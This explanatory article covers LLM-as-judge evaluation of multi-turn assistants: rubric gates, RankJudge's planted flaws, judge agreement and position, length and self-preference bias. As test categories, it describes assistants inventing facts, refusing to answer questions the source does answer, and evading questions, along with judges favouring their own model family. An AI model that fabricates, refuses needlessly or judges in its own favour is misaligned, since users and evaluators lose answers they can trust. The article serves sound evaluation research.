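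The rubric also determines what counts as an error. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan et al., 2026) uses GPT-5 to judge what voice assistants say in group conversations. In one, Karen thinks Africa has the most countries, Mia thinks Europe does, and they ask the assistant who is right. The reply "It's Africa, so Mia is correct" fails because it contradicts the conversation, in which Karen chose Africa. But the rubric ignores factual accuracy, so a reply that wrongly named Europe and agreed with Mia should pass. Shih and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated highly with human evaluation, but this doesn't show that the judge would catch factual errors.

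### Three questions for the restaurant replies

Three yes-or-no questions are enough to separate the restaurant replies:

1. Does the reply say whether the restaurant can take them on Friday?
2. Does the booking record support everything the reply states?
3. Does the reply avoid asking for something the user has already said?

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Share of yes answers | Score with a gate |
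|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.75 |

C gets a yes on question 2 because it makes no claims. A simple average gives B, C and D the same score, although their systems need different fixes. B's system misreports its data, C's doesn't answer, and D's loses track of the conversation. A judge that gave each of them 3 out of 5 would also hide these differences.

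The last column uses a scoring method from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of long conversations. If a reply fails a criterion marked as a "gate", its score is zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. In the table, question 2 is the gate, question 1 has a weight of 3 and question 3 has a weight of 1.

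One of the benchmark's conversations shows why gates are useful. A user mentions cat hair on the couch, chats about other things for more than 40 turns, and then asks for suggestions of ten flowers for the home. Lilies can kill cats, so a reply that includes them should fail even if the other nine suggestions are safe.

Ye and colleagues also report a strict score, which counts a reply only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the 22 model configurations on both measures, with 77.2% on the weighted score but only 41.1% on the strict one. Of the restaurant replies, only A would pass the strict test.

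### When the criteria conflict

Suppose the user asks whether the Green Fork has parking, which the booking record doesn't mention. "I don't have that information" is honest but doesn't answer the question, while "Yes, behind the building" answers it with an invented fact. Each reply fails one question in the rubric, so their average scores are equal. A judge asked only for a preference has no instructions on which failure is worse. Making question 2 a gate ranks the honest reply higher.

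The judge also has to check whether the source contains the answer, as in MTRAG's corrected metric. If the record did mention parking, "I don't have that information" would be a needless refusal.

ContextualJudgeBench (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measures judges' accuracy when the evaluation depends on supplied documents. It uses single exchanges, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RankJudge*, so it can't test whether a judge detects when an assistant contradicts an earlier turn or stops following an earlier instruction.

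### RankJudge: one planted flaw

RankJudge adds those errors. Each test is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one turn.

| Flaw | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts something correct that it said earlier |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule that the user set early on |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't contain |
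| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that the document states |
| Missing clarification | Guesses the meaning of an ambiguous question |
| Evasion | Talks around the question without giving the key details |
| Disorganized answer | Buries the correct answer in a muddled reply |

C fits "evasion" in Tang and colleagues' list of error types, but B and D have no exact match. They left out a separate type for plain factual errors, and they included failing to ask a necessary question but have no type for asking an unnecessary one. A judge's RankJudge result is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the judge would catch B or D.

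GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations based on machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company annual reports. It wrote the two conversations in each pair separately, because a judge could find an error inserted into an otherwise identical copy just by comparing the texts. Both conversations still give the assistant the same opportunity to show the flaw. To test for fabricated answers, for example, the user in both conversations asks about something missing from the document, and the assistant in the better one says it doesn't know.

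GPT-5.5 then checked that each conversation followed its plan, that the flaw appeared only in the intended turn, and that the document supported every claim in the other turns. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues removed the 118 pairs on which all the judges were right or all were wrong. They inspected 120 of the remaining 703 by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels. Most of these were among the hardest pairs, so they removed the 17 and then the hardest 5%, which left 652. Only 30 of those test disorganized answers, because it was hard to write a reply that was disorganized enough to count but not obviously bad.

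The judge receives the document, both conversations and the definitions of the flaws. It has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. Random guessing on a pair of three-turn conversations would earn credit about 2% of the time (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7), compared with 50% if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

### Results for 21 judges

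Tang and colleagues rated the judges and the pairs on a common Elo scale, like the one used in chess. A judge "wins" against a pair by earning full credit, and its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The ratings ranged from 762 to 1959. The last two columns of the table below apply this formula to a pair of median difficulty for each of two types of flaw. Missing clarification was the hardest type, with a median rating of 1525, and fabricated answers tied with unnecessary refusals as the easiest, at 849.

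| Judge | Rating | Chance of full credit, missing clarification | Chance of full credit, fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 74% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 867 | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 762 | 1% | 38% |

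The judges were much better at detecting something wrong in a reply than at detecting when the assistant should have asked a clarifying question. A judge can check an invented fact against the document, but to detect a missing clarification it has to recognize that the user's question had more than one reasonable meaning.

When judges no longer had to name the type of flaw, the gaps between their scores narrowed, but their ranking barely changed (Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the original). One pair of conversations about Monsanto's annual report shows how much the criteria can matter on a single test. All 21 judges identified the flaw as evasion and 17 chose the better conversation, but only 13 got full credit. GPT-5.5 named the right type and turn number but chose the wrong conversation, so the turn it flagged was in the better one.

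Weaker judges tended to call every flaw "evasion". The weakest used that label 42 percentage points too often and "unnecessary refusal" about 18 points too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro used each label within 2 points of the correct rate. In one pair, an assistant said it couldn't tell whether certain variables were learned, although the paper stated that they weren't. GPT-OSS 20B found the right conversation and turn but labelled the refusal as evasion. Tang and colleagues call this reading defensible, and their definitions of both flaws mention hedging. The mistake wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to block bad replies, but it would mislead one trying to work out why the system produces them.

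Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, so Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts, which added hints about easily confused flaws, a required comparison of the most likely types, decision rules and step-by-step questions. None of them made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.7, which adjusts its own reasoning length, stops too early. It wrote an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But several mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000, so longer reasoning does not guarantee accuracy. The researchers recommend changing the judge instead of the prompt, though they tested this on only one model. A better judge isn't always expensive, since Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per pair, less than a tenth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

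RankJudge also makes the task easier than it would be in practice by telling the judge that exactly one reply is flawed. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10 without seeing the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversation more than 4 points higher on average, but for the three weakest judges the gap was under 1 point. The ranking of judges based on these scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from direct comparisons, so a judge that is good at comparing conversations isn't necessarily as good at scoring them one at a time.

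### Judges that agree with each other

GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, three models from different companies, judged the replies in Hy-MultiTurn. Across 77,481 yes-or-no decisions, two judges agreed 94.1% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.84. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 64%. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than the other judges by about 4 percentage points, but all three ranked the tested models almost identically.

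This shows that replacing one judge with another would hardly change the ranking, but not that people would agree with the ranking. If all three judges missed reply D's needless question, they would be wrong despite agreeing perfectly. They also received the same criteria and notes on borderline cases, so a badly written criterion could cause all of them to make the same mistake. People spot-checked failed replies to confirm that the failures were real, which can catch a judge that is too harsh but not one that passes bad replies.

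Only human labels can show whether a judge agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where experts chose between two chatbot replies, and on *JudgeBench* (2024), which measures whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives kappas for eight of the judges. Each judge was given every MT-Bench pair in both orders, and position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the reply shown first was from one half.

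| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.041 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

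The judges score about equally well on MT-Bench. Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B are almost tied there, but Opus 4.6 is far ahead on JudgeBench. MT-Bench scores are therefore of very little help in choosing a judge to catch factual errors. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges might do better in normal use.

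MT-Bench verdicts matched the experts' 79% to 85% of the time, much more often than you would expect from the kappas. Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. If chance agreement were one third, as they estimate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 instead of 0.5. Ties may also contribute, because the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie, the kappas probably include them, and judges may handle them badly.

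Language model judges can agree well with people on narrower questions, such as whether a reply passed or a request was complete, as they did in NC-Bench and ToolTurns.

### Do judges favour their own models?

Ye and colleagues found no clear sign that judges favor models from their own family. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, they estimated that models from the judge's own family got an extra 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The adjustment matters because some judges are more lenient than others. GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5.5 a score of 75.0% and Qwen 3.6 gave it 80.3%, but Qwen gave every model higher scores. Compared with each judge's average over all the models, GPT-5.5 was 16.0 points ahead with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 16.5 with Qwen and 16.2 with DeepSeek.

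RankJudge appears to contradict this. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh as a judge and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge couldn't choose between them by favouring its own writing. Tang and colleagues call the shift self-preference, but more likely a model is better at spotting flaws that it would plant itself. The Opus 4.7 set had only 107 usable pairs, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

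FACTS Grounding's judges slightly favoured their own models. They gave one verdict on a whole reply, while the Hy-MultiTurn judges answered narrow questions with fixed criteria. Narrow questions may leave less room for bias, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Averaging scores from judges made by several companies, as Hy-MultiTurn does, reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If the budget covers only one judge, it should come from a company whose models aren't in the comparison.

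### The order of the replies

When a judge compares two replies, swapping their order can change the verdict. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002). Qwen 3 8B had the largest, 0.192, meaning it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time. It was also the most consistent judge when the researchers repeated the same test, with a reliability of 0.992. A judge that always picks the same position makes the same errors every time, so repeating a test can't reveal the bias.

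The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fairly small bias on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of summaries, found that Haiku gave inconsistent verdicts in the two orders for 908 comparisons. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 inconsistent comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second position. Developers therefore need to measure the bias with their own prompt and data.

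The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdicts disagree. This prevents the order from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judgments and can leave many comparisons undecided. *WARP* (2026), a study of retrieval systems for representing public opinion, used this method with five judges. Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties in 46% of comparisons, and DeepSeek v3.2 in 63% or 71%, depending on the setting.

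Those figures are surprising for Sonnet 4, whose position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.008. This may be partly because position bias is an average. A judge that wrongly favours the first reply in 20% of pairs and the second in another 20% has an average bias of zero, but 40% of its comparisons end as ties. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured how often swapping the replies changed the verdict. The median judge changed its verdict in 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, but GPT-4o mini did so in 38% of JudgeBench pairs. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Using a stronger judge may therefore help more than swapping the order, because it leaves fewer ties.

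Scoring each reply separately avoids the problem, but the judge then has to apply the same standard every time. In RankJudge's test of separate scoring, weak judges barely distinguished good conversations from flawed ones.

### Length and confident wording

Judges used to be known for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues cite research from around 2023 in which length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts. In their own tests, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

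That is almost too low, because the users whose votes *BLEUBERI* drew on tended to prefer the longer reply, and a judge that agreed with people should show some of the same tendency. Users probably preferred longer replies in part because they often contain more useful information. The result comes from one prompt and one way of calculating the effect, so developers should confirm it with another method before they stop checking for length bias. A simple check is to add a harmless but useless sentence to a reply and see if its score rises. Specific yes-or-no questions should also help, because extra words don't change whether the time in the booking record is 7.

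The effect of confident wording is harder to assess. The fabricated answers in RankJudge sounded as sure as the correct replies around them, yet they were among the easiest flaws to detect. All the judges had the document and could check each claim instead of relying on its tone, which suggests that supplying the source text is a good remedy. But RankJudge kept the tone the same throughout each conversation, so its results can't show how much confidence alone raises a score. A developer could measure that by comparing reply B with a version that begins "I think" and gives the same wrong time. Both should fail the question about the booking record.

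### Long conversations

A judge may also miss an error because of where it occurs. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well models that process audio detect unsafe content in spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. Detection depended substantially on which turn contained the unsafe content, and the pattern differed between audio and text. This task differs from checking whether a reply is grounded, but a judge that overlooks unsafe content in a particular turn could plausibly overlook a contradiction there too.

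Length alone doesn't seem to make judges disagree. In Hy-MultiTurn, judges agreed most (kappa 0.87) on tasks about picking out the right objects, which had 22 to 55 turns. They agreed less (kappa 0.77 to 0.79) on two kinds of task with only 12 to 21 turns. One tested whether the model held back from an unauthorized action, and the other tested whether it understood what a word like "it" referred to. Those judgments leave more room for interpretation. The long conversations may have caused little disagreement because the evaluation was split into specific questions, so judges didn't have to search 50 turns for anything that might be wrong.

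### Judges that can't do the task themselves

A model that overlooks a user's nut allergy when recommending a dessert will probably also overlook it when judging another model's recommendation. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests whether models use such details from earlier in a conversation, follow early instructions, edit a text over several turns and stay consistent. When judges received the whole conversation and had to evaluate the final reply, their pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of human raters only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The judges probably passed many of the bad replies, since the developers had picked conversations in which leading models often failed.

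The remedy was to have a person write a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. The judge can answer it from the final reply alone, and agreement with human raters rose to 93%. This experiment used models from 2024, and newer judges would probably do better with the full conversation. But the method lets a judge evaluate tasks it can't reliably do itself. In February 2026, Scale Labs made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge, although that model passes only about 54% of the benchmark's tests. Gupta and Siegel report in *MultiChallenge Update* that its verdicts match human ratings better than the previous judge's did. They also revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous.

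The 93% applies only to conversations for which someone has already worked out what matters. The developers also left out tests whose questions were too hard for the judges to answer. In live use, nobody has written "Does the reply avoid asking how many people are coming?" before the user says "There are two of us." A language model could write such questions from the history, but if it overlooks the user's first message, it won't write the question that would catch reply D.
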